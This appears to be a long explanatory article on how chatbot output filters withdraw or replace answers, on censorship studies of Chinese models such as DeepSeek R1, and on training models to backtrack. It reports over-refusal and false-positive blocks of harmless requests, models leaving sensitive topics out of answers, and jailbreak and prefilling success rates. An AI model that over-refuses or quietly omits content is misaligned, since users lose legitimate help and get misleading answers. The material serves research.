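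Because the second check can only overrule a block, it can also let harmful answers through. Wang and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Retraining the moderator reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 17.18 to 12.03 per cent, but adding the second check raised it slightly, to 12.51 per cent.

A larger moderator can avoid many false alarms without predicting the rest of the answer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had an over-refusal rate of 11.41 per cent in the GPT-4o test, though more jailbreaks got past it. Adding FreoStream to this version lowered the rate to 6.92 per cent. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives its original rate as 16.73 per cent in that comparison and as about 11 per cent elsewhere.

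Predicting the rest of the answer can also cause over-blocking. StreamGuard may stop an answer because most of the likely endings are harmful, even though the model would have written a harmless one. Nobody can check such a decision against the finished answer, because the model never finishes it.

The model also keeps generating text while FreoStream's second check runs. If the check took 2 seconds and the model generated 50 tokens per second, an app with asynchronous filtering would display another 100 tokens before it could retract the answer. The operator could avoid this by pausing the display whenever the first check flags something. This would delay only flagged answers, but some harmless ones would pause for a couple of seconds before continuing.

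## What replaces a withdrawn answer, and what stays in the conversation

After an output filter flags an answer, the app can erase the text and display a stock sentence, stop and leave the partial text, leave the text and add a warning, or pass the request to another model. The operator also chooses whether the withdrawn text stays in the model's context for the next turn, and users can't see that choice.

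### From halting to erasing in Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, seems to have switched in early 2026 from leaving partial answers on screen to removing them entirely. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who writes fiction with the site says that for more than a year, the model had stopped where the filter found a violation, and the user could adjust the wording and continue the scene. Now the model would write for a while, and then the entire answer would vanish and "Content blocked" would appear. A user in another thread, *Content blocked bug*, describes the same change. A post by Balinor, also a forum user, lists a related complaint made no later than 16 March 2026.

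Some of the erased answers seem to have been harmless. One user entered "A child is sitting with his mother in a café eating ice cream" and watched a complete answer appear, then disappear. Another recovered an erased passage from a screen recording. The passage is about a young man who has just got rid of an explosive collar, and it breaks off at "He is free".

A reply that later posters attribute to Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that he had not seen the change, that the filtering seemed to be "working as intended" and that a recording would help. Users objected that they would have to record every session to catch an unpredictable deletion. Google doesn't appear to have confirmed the change, so the evidence for it is user reports.

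Google documents the "Content blocked" message and tells developers that a block during streaming arrives as an error event, but not what to do with text that arrived before the error. One forum user recommended connecting to Google's API through a separate app, Chatbox, where the filter still intervenes but the user can see what the model had generated. If that is right, the same block causes a retraction in one app and a halt in another.

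Several users also complained that moving the safety sliders in AI Studio made no difference. The sliders control filters that are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google has other protections, including one for child safety, that nobody can switch off. The child in the café may have triggered one of these, though Google hasn't commented on that case.

The evidence about Google's consumer app, Gemini, is thinner and consists mainly of one forum member's old remark that the app usually erases the whole response. Developer documentation is also an unreliable guide to a consumer app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were moderated more strongly on sensitive prompts in their apps than through their APIs.

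### Warnings and deletions in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has often displayed a warning when its filters flagged content. In the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT Experiments*, researchers who study world news received the warning "This content may violate our content policy" while using ChatGPT to summarise a Russian television broadcast.

In February 2025, OpenAI removed many of these warnings. Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour at the company, said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*. Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025) reports a spokesperson as saying that the change did not affect the model's responses and that warnings would still appear in some cases.

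OpenAI's help pages still described warnings in June 2026. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools scan both users' prompts and the model's answers. When they find a problem, OpenAI typically either warns the user or blocks the model from responding, and it may also prevent the user from sharing the chat. Since the warning is an alternative to a block, the answer presumably stays readable, as it did when Qwen displayed a warning over a finished answer. The page doesn't mention deleting an answer the user has already seen.

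Some users say that ChatGPT does this too. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for simple things such as an email about a survey deadline. ChatGPT would write an answer, immediately delete it and display a notice that the request might violate its policy. The user started taking quick screenshots. *AI Censorship and Historical Record* (2025), an anonymous blog post, describes an app that repeatedly replaced its own lists of personality traits with a suicide warning and a hotline number. These two individual accounts can't show how common such deletions are.

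OpenAI has since described a way to intervene without deleting anything. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page from July 2026, explains that an extra check can delay an answer on either subject. If the answer is safe, it continues after the check. Otherwise, the product "may not return the content". The page doesn't say whether the delay can begin after part of the answer is on the screen, or what would then happen to that part.

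### Speech that the app can't take back

ChatGPT's voice mode can't erase words the user has already heard, so a filter can only interrupt. In *Losing the plot*, a blogger practising Spanish on a walk describes how the conversation would break off and a different voice would say, "My guidelines won't let me talk about that." The filter stopped the audio but left the text, so the written transcript contained more of the answer than the voice had spoken.

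Users often couldn't tell what had triggered an interruption. In *Advanced voice mode constantly interrupting me*, one user wondered whether the system was flagging their own voice or the message it was about to speak, and suspected background noise. In *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*, another user heard the sentence in the title every few seconds, whatever the subject. The sound of the model's voice, rather than its words, may have triggered some interruptions. According to Windows Central, OpenAI planned at the voice mode's launch to use an output classifier to detect when the model strayed from its approved voices.

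### How Character.AI labels a blocked reply

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, shows one notice when the AI's reply fails its check and another when the user's message does. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Filters are Ruining the Fun* reports that the notice for a reply begins, "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines", and invites the user to report a false positive. The notice for a user's message says the message "wasn't sent", according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

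Unlike a stock refusal, the first notice shows the user that the model wrote a reply, but not whether any of it had appeared on the screen. Character.AI appears to have published no description of when its output filter acts, so the notice alone isn't evidence of retraction.

Reports from different users may also conflict because the users have different versions of the app. When people complained that Character.AI's filters had changed, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had made no major changes but was always testing small adjustments, and that some users might have encountered one.

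### Passing the request to another Claude model

Anthropic has moved from error messages to automatic replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 users received an error when their message triggered the filter for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests rephrasing the message or manually switching to the older Sonnet 4.

When a filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering, newer versions of the Claude app switch models by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 takes over for biology questions and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. The app shows a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and keeps using the substitute for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

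If users turn this feature off, the app pauses instead and lets them edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Some requests get no substitute answer. For example, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the filters directly block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

Anthropic did not always tell users when it switched them to a weaker model. A user who doesn't know about the switch may take the weaker model's answer for the best that Fable 5 can do. In June 2026, after critics objected to silent downgrades, the company told Fortune (2026) that requests about developing advanced language models would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

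The help pages mention blocks that occur after Claude starts responding, but they don't say what happens to the text already on the screen. They say the app "re-runs" the request, which suggests a new answer, though the first attempt could remain visible above it.

Developers get more detail. If they haven't arranged for a substitute model, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation they can display. If they have, the stream contains a marker naming both models at the point where the second takes over. Anthropic charges for text that the first model streamed before the interruption, even though an app without a substitute is supposed to discard it.

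### What the model reads on the next turn

A language model doesn't retain the previous turn by itself. With each new question, the app or the operator's server sends the model the conversation so far, and the model treats that record as what happened. The operator can therefore erase an answer from the screen and keep it in the record, or do the reverse.

In the household cleaner example, suppose the user reads about the toxic gas from bleach and ammonia before the app replaces the answer with "Sorry, I can't help with that." The user then asks a second question.

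| Second question | If the withdrawn text stays in the record | If the stock sentence takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| "What does that gas do to you?" | The model can tell which gas the user means | The model has to guess or ask |
| "Please go on." | The model can continue the withdrawn answer | The model has nothing to continue |
| "Why did you delete your answer?" | The model finds an ordinary answer and no sign of a deletion | The model finds a refusal and may try to justify it |

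If the withdrawn text stays in the model's context, the conversation can continue sensibly, which is what the user wants if the filter made a mistake. But if the text was the first half of a recipe for a weapon, a user who writes "Please go on" is requesting the second half, and the model still has the first half to work from. The output filter then has to catch the continuation as well. An input filter that reads the whole conversation may also block harmless questions because the withdrawn text is still there.

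Removing the text avoids these problems but leaves the user and the model with different versions of the conversation. If the user says that the model just mentioned bleach, the model may deny it because the mention is missing from its version. If the user pastes the removed text into the next message, the model receives it as the user's words instead of its own.

The model can't reliably explain the deletion in either case, because neither record mentions a filter. The operator could add a note saying that outside software had withdrawn an answer about cleaning products. The model could then report what happened without having the text itself. (A model trained to discard its own draft raises the same issue, since the discarded draft may or may not remain available to it.)

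### What providers tell developers to do with the history

When a refusal comes without a substitute, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the whole conversation. If they continue without doing so, Claude will keep refusing. The sample code clears the entire history. In the cleaning example, the model would then receive "What does that gas do to you?" as the first message of a new conversation.

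When a second model takes over a streamed answer, Anthropic instructs the developer to keep the first model's partial text and send it back on the next turn, along with the second model's continuation and the marker between them. The developer must remove the first model's reasoning from before the marker. If the app wasn't streaming, Anthropic omits the partial text and the second model starts without it. In both cases, the record matches what the user could read.

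For about an hour, Anthropic also keeps a record of which model took over and sends later questions in that conversation straight to it, if they are again sent with permission to use a substitute. The record uses a coded fingerprint of the conversation, not the messages themselves.

In the Claude app, the user's original request can stay in the conversation after a switch to another model. Anthropic warns that the request may trigger the filter again if the user returns to the first model, and recommends editing it. The filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so the user may not have typed the text that caused the block. The help pages don't cover whether a partial answer also stays in the conversation.

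Strands Agents, a programming toolkit that works with Amazon's Bedrock, by default overwrites a user's message in the history when a filter blocks it, so that the message won't cause later questions to fail. The default replacement is "[User input redacted.]", according to the Strands Agents reference pages. The toolkit can also overwrite the model's output, but only if the developer turns that option on. Under the default settings, a flagged answer may therefore stay in the history.

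Copilot, DeepSeek's app, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Character.AI appear to have no public documentation of whether a withdrawn answer stays in the record. Saved chats don't settle the question. The ChatGPT user who received suicide warnings reported that the warnings were still there when the conversation was first saved, but that blank spaces later replaced them. The blanks show what the app displayed afterwards, but the model may have been given different text.

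### Research on users' reactions

No published user study appears to test the effect of watching a chatbot's answer disappear. The nearest research concerns refusals and moderation in general. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, to estimate how the possibility of a refusal affects which model people prefer and whether they make risky requests. Lan Gao and colleagues studied companies' moderation policies and the experiences of everyday users, according to UChicago Computer Science.

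An experiment could use the same question and the same flagged answer for everyone. Some participants would see the answer vanish, others would see it stop partway, and a third group would see only the refusal. The researchers could also vary whether the app explains the intervention, then ask participants what they think happened and how much they trust the next answer.

Forum complaints can't replace such a test. The AI Studio thread had 322 replies by 20 November 2026, according to a topic list under another post by Balinor, and many of the posters were angry. But people who don't mind a deletion, or never notice one, have little reason to join a thread about it, and some of the angriest users posted repeatedly.

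## What a withdrawn answer reveals about the model

A genuine recording of a withdrawn answer supports only the conclusion that the served model produced the text in that conversation and some check later rejected it. People who save these answers often treat them as a glimpse of what the chatbot really thinks, but the operator's instructions, settings and search results may all have shaped the text.

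A withdrawn answer shows what the model's training failed to prevent, such as DeepSeek's answer about mass detention in Xinjiang. But readers often go further and conclude that the deleted text is the model's real view, that it shows the model before safety training, or that it must be true or dangerous.

### Is it the model's real view?

A withdrawn answer can be read as evidence of the model's position because the model generated it, while the replacement is usually a script. If the model also gave much the same answer however people worded the question, it would be reasonable to call that answer its usual position.

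One captured answer can't establish what a model would write if asked directly, because the user may have steered it, as Roose did when he asked Bing about a shadow self. Lines written for a character without rules show that the model can write such a character, but they are weak evidence of what it would write outside that role.

The same question can also get different answers by chance. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in Simplified Chinese, why China's former foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. Four answers cited the official report of his dismissal and widespread reports of an extramarital affair. The other denied that he had been dismissed and described a "normal cadre rotation". Someone who saw only one of these answers couldn't tell whether it was typical.

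The language of the question can also change the answer, as it did when DeepSeek's app gave Deutsche Welle two different positions on Taiwan. Neither answer is better evidence of the model's real view.

### Does it show the model before safety training?

Deleted answers often contain what a company would train its model to avoid, but they come from the same safety-trained model as the answers that stay on screen. Safety training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next, before the public uses it. An output filter checks the text the model has written and does not change the weights.

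Some of DeepSeek's deleted answers even look like products of training, such as the ones that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan.

In the study by Ablove and colleagues, the questions that drew an aligned refusal drew one in only three of five runs on average. A full answer in one of the other runs reveals a gap in the training, but not what the model would have written without that training. Finding that out would require the base model, the version from before the company trained it to hold conversations and refuse requests. Some companies publish their base models.

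### Is it true, or harmful?

A deletion can be a reasonable clue that an answer was accurate or that it was dangerous. A censor has more reason to remove an accurate account of a massacre than an obvious fiction, and Qwen's deleted answer about who leads China was correct. A filter that detects dangerous material better than chance will delete a larger share of dangerous answers than of harmless ones.

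The removal of an answer is not evidence that it was accurate. The filters check whether an answer breaks the operator's rules, and both accurate and inaccurate answers can break them. Similarly, a deleted threat to hack someone is not evidence that the chatbot could do it. Language models also make things up. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) examined 156,486 answers from 14 models about political figures. An evaluating model, given each person's Wikipedia page for reference, marked 8.8 per cent of the answers as hallucinations. Those models are now old, and newer ones may make up less.

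False alarms weaken the inference that a withdrawn answer was harmful. Copilot's definition of "gyatt" is one example. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which tested how well models answer questions about companies' annual reports, describes another. The developer interface of Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, rejected six questions about the games company Nintendo as "high risk", although Nintendo's report contained nothing politically sensitive. These were blocks rather than retractions, but they show that a filter can flag content that isn't harmful in any ordinary sense.

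### Why saved examples can't give a rate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers about a government, and 100 of them are critical. An output filter deletes 90 of the critical answers and 45 of the other 900. Critical answers then make up 10 per cent of what the model wrote but 67 per cent of what the filter deleted.

Users select again when they decide which deleted answers to post. Suppose they share half of the critical ones but only one in fifteen of the others, which make duller posts. The public then sees 45 critical answers and three others, so 94 per cent of the published examples are critical. Hardly anyone records the 865 answers that stayed on the screen.

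These numbers are invented, but both kinds of selection affect the real cases. More screenshots wouldn't solve the problem, because they would be selected in the same ways. Measuring a rate requires choosing the questions in advance and counting every answer, including the unremarkable ones.

### Asking the app, the developer interface and the downloadable model

A better test is to ask the same questions of three versions of a system: the consumer app, the developer interface, and the downloadable model running on the researcher's own computer. If an answer about "Tank Man" disappears only in the app, the app's filter is the likely cause. If the downloaded model also refuses to answer, its training is probably responsible, because no company server is involved.

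| Comparison | What a difference may isolate | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| App and developer interface | The app's filter and the way it displays text | Hidden instructions, web search, model version, and any filter on the interface |
| Developer interface and downloaded model | Filters and instructions on the company's servers | Model version, settings for random choice, and the format of the prompt |
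| Downloaded model and its base model | Training in conversation and refusal | Everything else the model learned in that training, including how to answer a question at all |

Researchers can remove some of these confounds by switching search off, using the same model version throughout and giving the downloaded model any instructions the operator has published. They also need many runs. If an answer survives 60 per cent of the time in the app and 40 per cent through the interface, they need about 95 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

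Spörer made part of this comparison almost by accident. Moonshot's own interface refused 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6, including the six about Nintendo. When Spörer sent the same requests through a proxy, an outside company that passes them on to Moonshot's servers, the model answered all 20. The model was the same, so the refusals must have depended on the route.

With DeepSeek, by contrast, the model changed while the route stayed the same. Spörer asked R1, V3.1 and V3.2 about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, and included passages from its annual report, which quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. All three models refused the same five questions, and DeepSeek's interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Three models are unlikely to have refused the same five questions independently, so the best explanation is an input filter that reacted to the quoted speech.

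In this test of eight models from Chinese companies, 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08 per cent) ended in a refusal, not counting the 20 that Kimi answered through the proxy. Three of the models never refused, but Spörer reached all three through proxies, so their makers' own interfaces may still filter such questions.

Changing the filter settings of a single model can also give misleading results, though it looks like an even cleaner test. Noels and colleagues ran Google's Gemini with its adjustable filters off and then at their default level. But their list of models gives a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the filters are only one possible reason for any difference between the two sets of answers.

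### DeepSeek's reasoning compared with its answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's official developer interface in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. For each topic they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on "this social issue in China".

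Only 12 topics (1.9 per cent) produced no answer. The interface rejected four of them with the "Content Exists Risk" error and returned an empty reply to the other eight. The error suggests a filter, while an empty reply could have several causes.

For the remaining topics, the researchers compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answer. They calculated

relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer / topic keywords in the reasoning) × 100.

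The score was zero in 72 cases because the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic and the answer contained none. These cases make up 11.4 per cent of the 634 topics that received an answer. The paper describes them as 11.1 per cent of the valid answers, but that figure is their share of all 646 topics.

This is evidence that R1 could start on a subject and then leave it out of the answer. The score is crude, though, because an answer scores zero whether it changes the subject or discusses it in other words. The researchers examined the zero-score answers and found that they mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action, which makes deliberate avoidance more plausible.

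The researchers also tried 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, and none scored zero. Twenty topics is a small sample, though. If harmless topics scored zero 11 per cent of the time, a set of 20 would still contain no zeros about 9 per cent of the time. The full range of scores gives better evidence, since answers on the sensitive topics scored significantly lower than answers on the harmless ones (p = 0.001 for particular events and p = 0.029 for general themes).

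In a second test, Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek's V3 model write answers from R1's reasoning and treated them as the answers R1 should have written. R1's answers on particular events often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency" (missing from 52 answers) and "objective" (missing from 82). The missing words may partly reflect a difference in style, because V3 is a different model with its own training.

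Neither test shows what caused the omissions. Training could have taught R1 to leave a subject out of its final answer, and the researchers note that DeepSeek hasn't said whether any filter operates between the reasoning and the answer. The downloadable model can help identify the cause because people can run it without DeepSeek's servers.

### Refusals in the downloadable R1

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1's political restrictions persist in the downloadable version. They collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that three other models flagged as unsafe. They kept only the questions that R1 refused or answered with a slogan, which left 10,030.

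In 97.3 per cent of these cases, R1 gave a formulaic answer that praised China or repeated the official position. It refused openly in the other 2.7 per cent. The space for its reasoning was empty in every case.

The 10,030 questions can't show how often R1 restricts its answers, because the researchers selected them for that behaviour. A separate test gives a better estimate, using 2,880 new questions that were not screened for how R1 responded, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 gave a restricted answer to all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

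These rates are far higher than the ones Qiu and colleagues found. Naseh and colleagues mainly tested the full R1. They found that the six distilled models, smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, restricted their answers to no more than 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 questions. Qiu and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that the rates differ because the earlier study used distilled models, which may have had stricter moderation.

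Part of the gap comes from the counting method, since an official slogan about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan" and would pass the keyword test. The wording of the requests probably matters too. Qiu and colleagues asked for a comment on a topic, and R1 almost always reasoned before answering. Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions, but they saw no restriction when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles.

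DeepSeek's V3 gave restricted answers to about 13 per cent of the 10,030 questions. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud rather than on DeepSeek's servers, but Azure has its own filters.

DeepSeek's app and the downloadable R1 model have given the same refusal, word for word. Ablove and colleagues counted 36 identical aligned refusals among their 1,200 DeepSeek chats. They began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and went on to describe an AI assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. The downloadable R1 produced the same two sentences when Naseh and colleagues asked it to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square. The app in the first study ran V3, not R1, but the match suggests that DeepSeek trained both models on the same refusal.

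Identical wording is poor evidence of an outside filter. Noels and colleagues assumed that a refusal repeated word for word across many answers was a preset message triggered by a moderation rule. By that standard, the 36 DeepSeek refusals would count as the work of a filter.

Naseh and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn a fixed refusal. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus ten questions about Taiwan, each of the ten answered with the same refusal. The trained model then gave restricted answers to 98.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. When they trained it with ten randomly chosen restricted answers instead, mostly slogans, the figure was 82 per cent.

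QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran the downloadable version. They report that the model's official web chatbot was much stricter, but they give no figures. A user who saw only the web version could easily have blamed the model for restrictions that the service added.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

Studies from 2026 suggest that political restrictions are still common in Chinese models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and Doubao. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. Beijing and Shanghai became Washington and Atlanta in one version and invented towns in another.

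The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version of a request that was about China. They treated the American and invented settings about equally, so place names alone didn't cause the refusals. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

This design avoids a problem that affects comparisons between countries, where models differ in many ways besides politics. Liu and colleagues also tried such a comparison. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243) and disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

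Their experiment can't show whether training or a filter caused the refusals. For instance, they counted a "data_inspection_failed" error from Qwen's service as a refusal. They point out that the distinction matters outside China, because a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction in the weights is copied along with the model.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. A model passed a question if its answer acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided Beijing's terms. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese companies may have deliberately trained their models to spread Beijing's position abroad.

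The evidence is too thin for that. DeepSeek's result could have come from four of the ten questions changing in the same direction while the other six stayed the same. If each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also scored the answers, with a second reviewer for unclear cases, and a carefully neutral answer could fail. All the requests went through a proxy, which may have bypassed filters on the companies' own interfaces.

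None of these 2026 studies put the same questions to an app, its developer interface and the downloadable model. The evidence that newer models restrict political answers is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part of the system restricts them.

### What would remain without the filter

If DeepSeek had switched off its output filter in early 2025, users could have kept many of the answers that disappeared, but they would still have received refusals and slogans from the model itself. Naseh and colleagues found both in a version of R1 that runs without DeepSeek's servers, so no change to the app could have removed them.

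Restrictions trained into a model are harder to notice than a retraction, which at least shows the user that the system has withheld something. The answer that denied Qin Gang's dismissal looked like any other, and a reader who knew nothing about him would have had no reason to doubt it. Ablove and colleagues argue that this would make training well suited to censorship if it were reliable enough, but in their tests Qwen gave the revised account only once in five attempts.

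Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such training either. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 restricted Taiwan examples to the small Qwen model's training, the model restricted 95.5 per cent of its answers about Taiwan. It scored 81.2 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6 per cent without those examples, and its scores on two other tests rose slightly. R1's empty reasoning offered a clue, but only to users who could see the reasoning and knew what a blank meant.

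## Backtracking trained into the model, and how to display it

Software outside the model probably rejected the text in the retractions described so far. Researchers have also trained language models to withdraw their own output, a method called backtracking. The model writes a special symbol, other software removes some or all of the text before it, and the model continues differently. This has reduced unsafe answers in experiments, but if an app streams the model's drafts, users can still see text appear and then disappear.

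### The reset token

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to use a reset token, which discards everything written so far in an answer. Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon had earlier proposed a backspace token that removed one token at a time and could be used repeatedly, without limit. Zhang and colleagues assumed at most one reset per answer, which let them use standard training methods.

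In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. A model without the reset token replied "Certainly!" and wrote the manifesto. The model with the token wrote "Sure," then reset and asked the user to explain the request "in a non-violent way".

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that the researchers built as follows:

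1. They took a request with one safe and one unsafe answer.
2. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the resulting fragment unsafe.
3. They gave the model the request and the fragment, and trained it to continue with a reset token and the safe answer.

Training minimises the quantity

−log *p*(reset + safe answer | request + unsafe fragment) − log *p*(safe answer | request),

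where *p* is the probability the model gives to the text before the bar when it has already read the text after it. The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to reset after an unsafe fragment. The second shrinks as it becomes more likely to answer safely from the start. Neither term includes the probability of writing the fragment, so the model gets no reward for producing unsafe drafts.

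The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to teach the model when to reset. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

| Better answer | Worse answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe fragment, reset, safe answer | The whole unsafe answer | Reset if the draft is unsafe |
| The whole safe answer | Safe fragment, reset, unsafe answer | Don't reset if the draft is safe |

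Both answers in a pair begin with the same fragment, so its probability cancels out in the comparison, and again training does not reward the model for writing it.

In the second kind of pair, the worse answer contains a needless reset but also ends with unsafe text, so the model may learn to avoid only the unsafe ending. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would penalise a needless reset between two safe answers, but left it out for simplicity.

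A model trained to backtrack writes the draft, detects the fault and writes the replacement itself, unlike a model behind an output filter. The discarded draft stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this can help make the new answer safer. Seth Lazar's description of Bing deleting its own message would be nearly accurate for such a model, although other software would still have to erase the text.

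### Results from 2024

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,033 dangerous requests. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, no resets | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Both stages, no resets | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| First stage, with resets | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Both stages, with resets | 1.5% | 6.1% |

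According to the paper's abstract, Llama's rate fell from 6.1 to 1.5 per cent. The 6.1 seems to be a mistake, since it is Gemma's final rate, and Llama's starting rate in the detailed results is 5.3 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from the second stage. Llama reset on 0.2 per cent of the dangerous requests after the first stage and on 49.9 per cent after the second. The ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to only about one request in 20, so many of these resets must have discarded either harmless drafts or drafts that the ordinary model would not have started. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the needless resets and give an example in which the model discarded one refusal and wrote another.

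The resets also slowed responses to the dangerous requests. The first useful token arrived about one second later on average, and useful output per second fell by about 12 per cent. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. An operator can make the reset token less likely. A small reduction in its likelihood recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety, but the largest reduction the researchers tried doubled the share of unsafe answers.

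Llama Guard 2 selected the unsafe fragments for training and also classified the final answers. The model may therefore have learned partly what this classifier flags, which isn't quite the same as what is harmful. The figures also come from small 2024 models, so they don't show how well the method would work in a current chatbot.

The reset token helped most against prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that." This attack succeeded against Llama 85 per cent of the time without resets and 2.6 per cent with them. AutoDAN, a program that writes long, elaborate jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 37 per cent of the time with resets, down from 84 per cent.

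The AutoDAN result also shows that a reset doesn't guarantee a safe replacement. Llama reset in 84.5 per cent of these attempts. Even if the other 15.5 per cent all succeeded, at least 21.5 per cent of all attempts must have produced unsafe text after a reset. Zhang and colleagues report that replacements were almost always safe, but that evidently doesn't hold for this attack.

### Removing part of an answer

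If a model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment, a full reset discards the good code too. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to withdraw only the offending passage. The model writes a backtrack symbol, copies the passage, writes a replacement and continues. Each type of violation can have its own symbol, so an operator can, for example, relax the rule on medical information for a medical researcher without relaxing the rule on racism.

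In the main test, models continued 100 answers that the researchers had started, each of which began helpfully and then turned toxic. An ordinary Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters continued harmfully in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained to reset and 9 per cent for BSAFE. The comparison probably overstates BSAFE's advantage, because its training examples had much the same structure as the test. The description of the experiment also attributes the reset method to Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, so the 45 per cent figure may not apply to Zhang and colleagues' reset token.

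Much of the same team later found a serious flaw in BSAFE. In Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a judging model chose a standard model's answers over those of a BSAFE-trained model 71.8 per cent of the time. The 2025 paper had found almost no change in scores on mathematics problems, but those scores evidently didn't measure the quality of ordinary answers.

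With the 2026 method, the model also doesn't need to copy out the bad passage. It writes one symbol for the type of violation and another that means "backtrack by X tokens". If it has written 300 tokens and the last 40 are objectionable, it writes the symbol for backtracking by 40. The display software removes those 40 tokens, and the answer continues after the 260th.

To create training examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each violation began. Finding that point in an ordinary harmful answer is harder. For their streaming moderator, Alibaba's team generated several continuations from each point in an answer and marked a token as unsafe only if both the continuations and a judging model indicated a violation (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

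After training on about 300,000 such examples, the model generated its own answers for further training. A second language model, the critic, checked them for violations, and the training system assigned a reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
| Withdrew a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Withdrew a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
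| Withdrew harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should withdraw a passage. Let *q* be the probability that the passage contains a violation, and suppose the rest of the answer will be good. The average reward is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* for leaving the passage in and *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5*q* − 0.5 for withdrawing it. The two are equal at *q* = 3/7, so a model that maximises its reward should backtrack when *q* is above about 43 per cent, which means it will sometimes withdraw text that is probably harmless.

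A model that writes something harmful and withdraws it gets the same reward as one that never writes it. This makes sense only if users never see the withdrawn text, as the researchers assume. In an app that displays every token immediately, the reward would not penalize harmful text that users had already seen.

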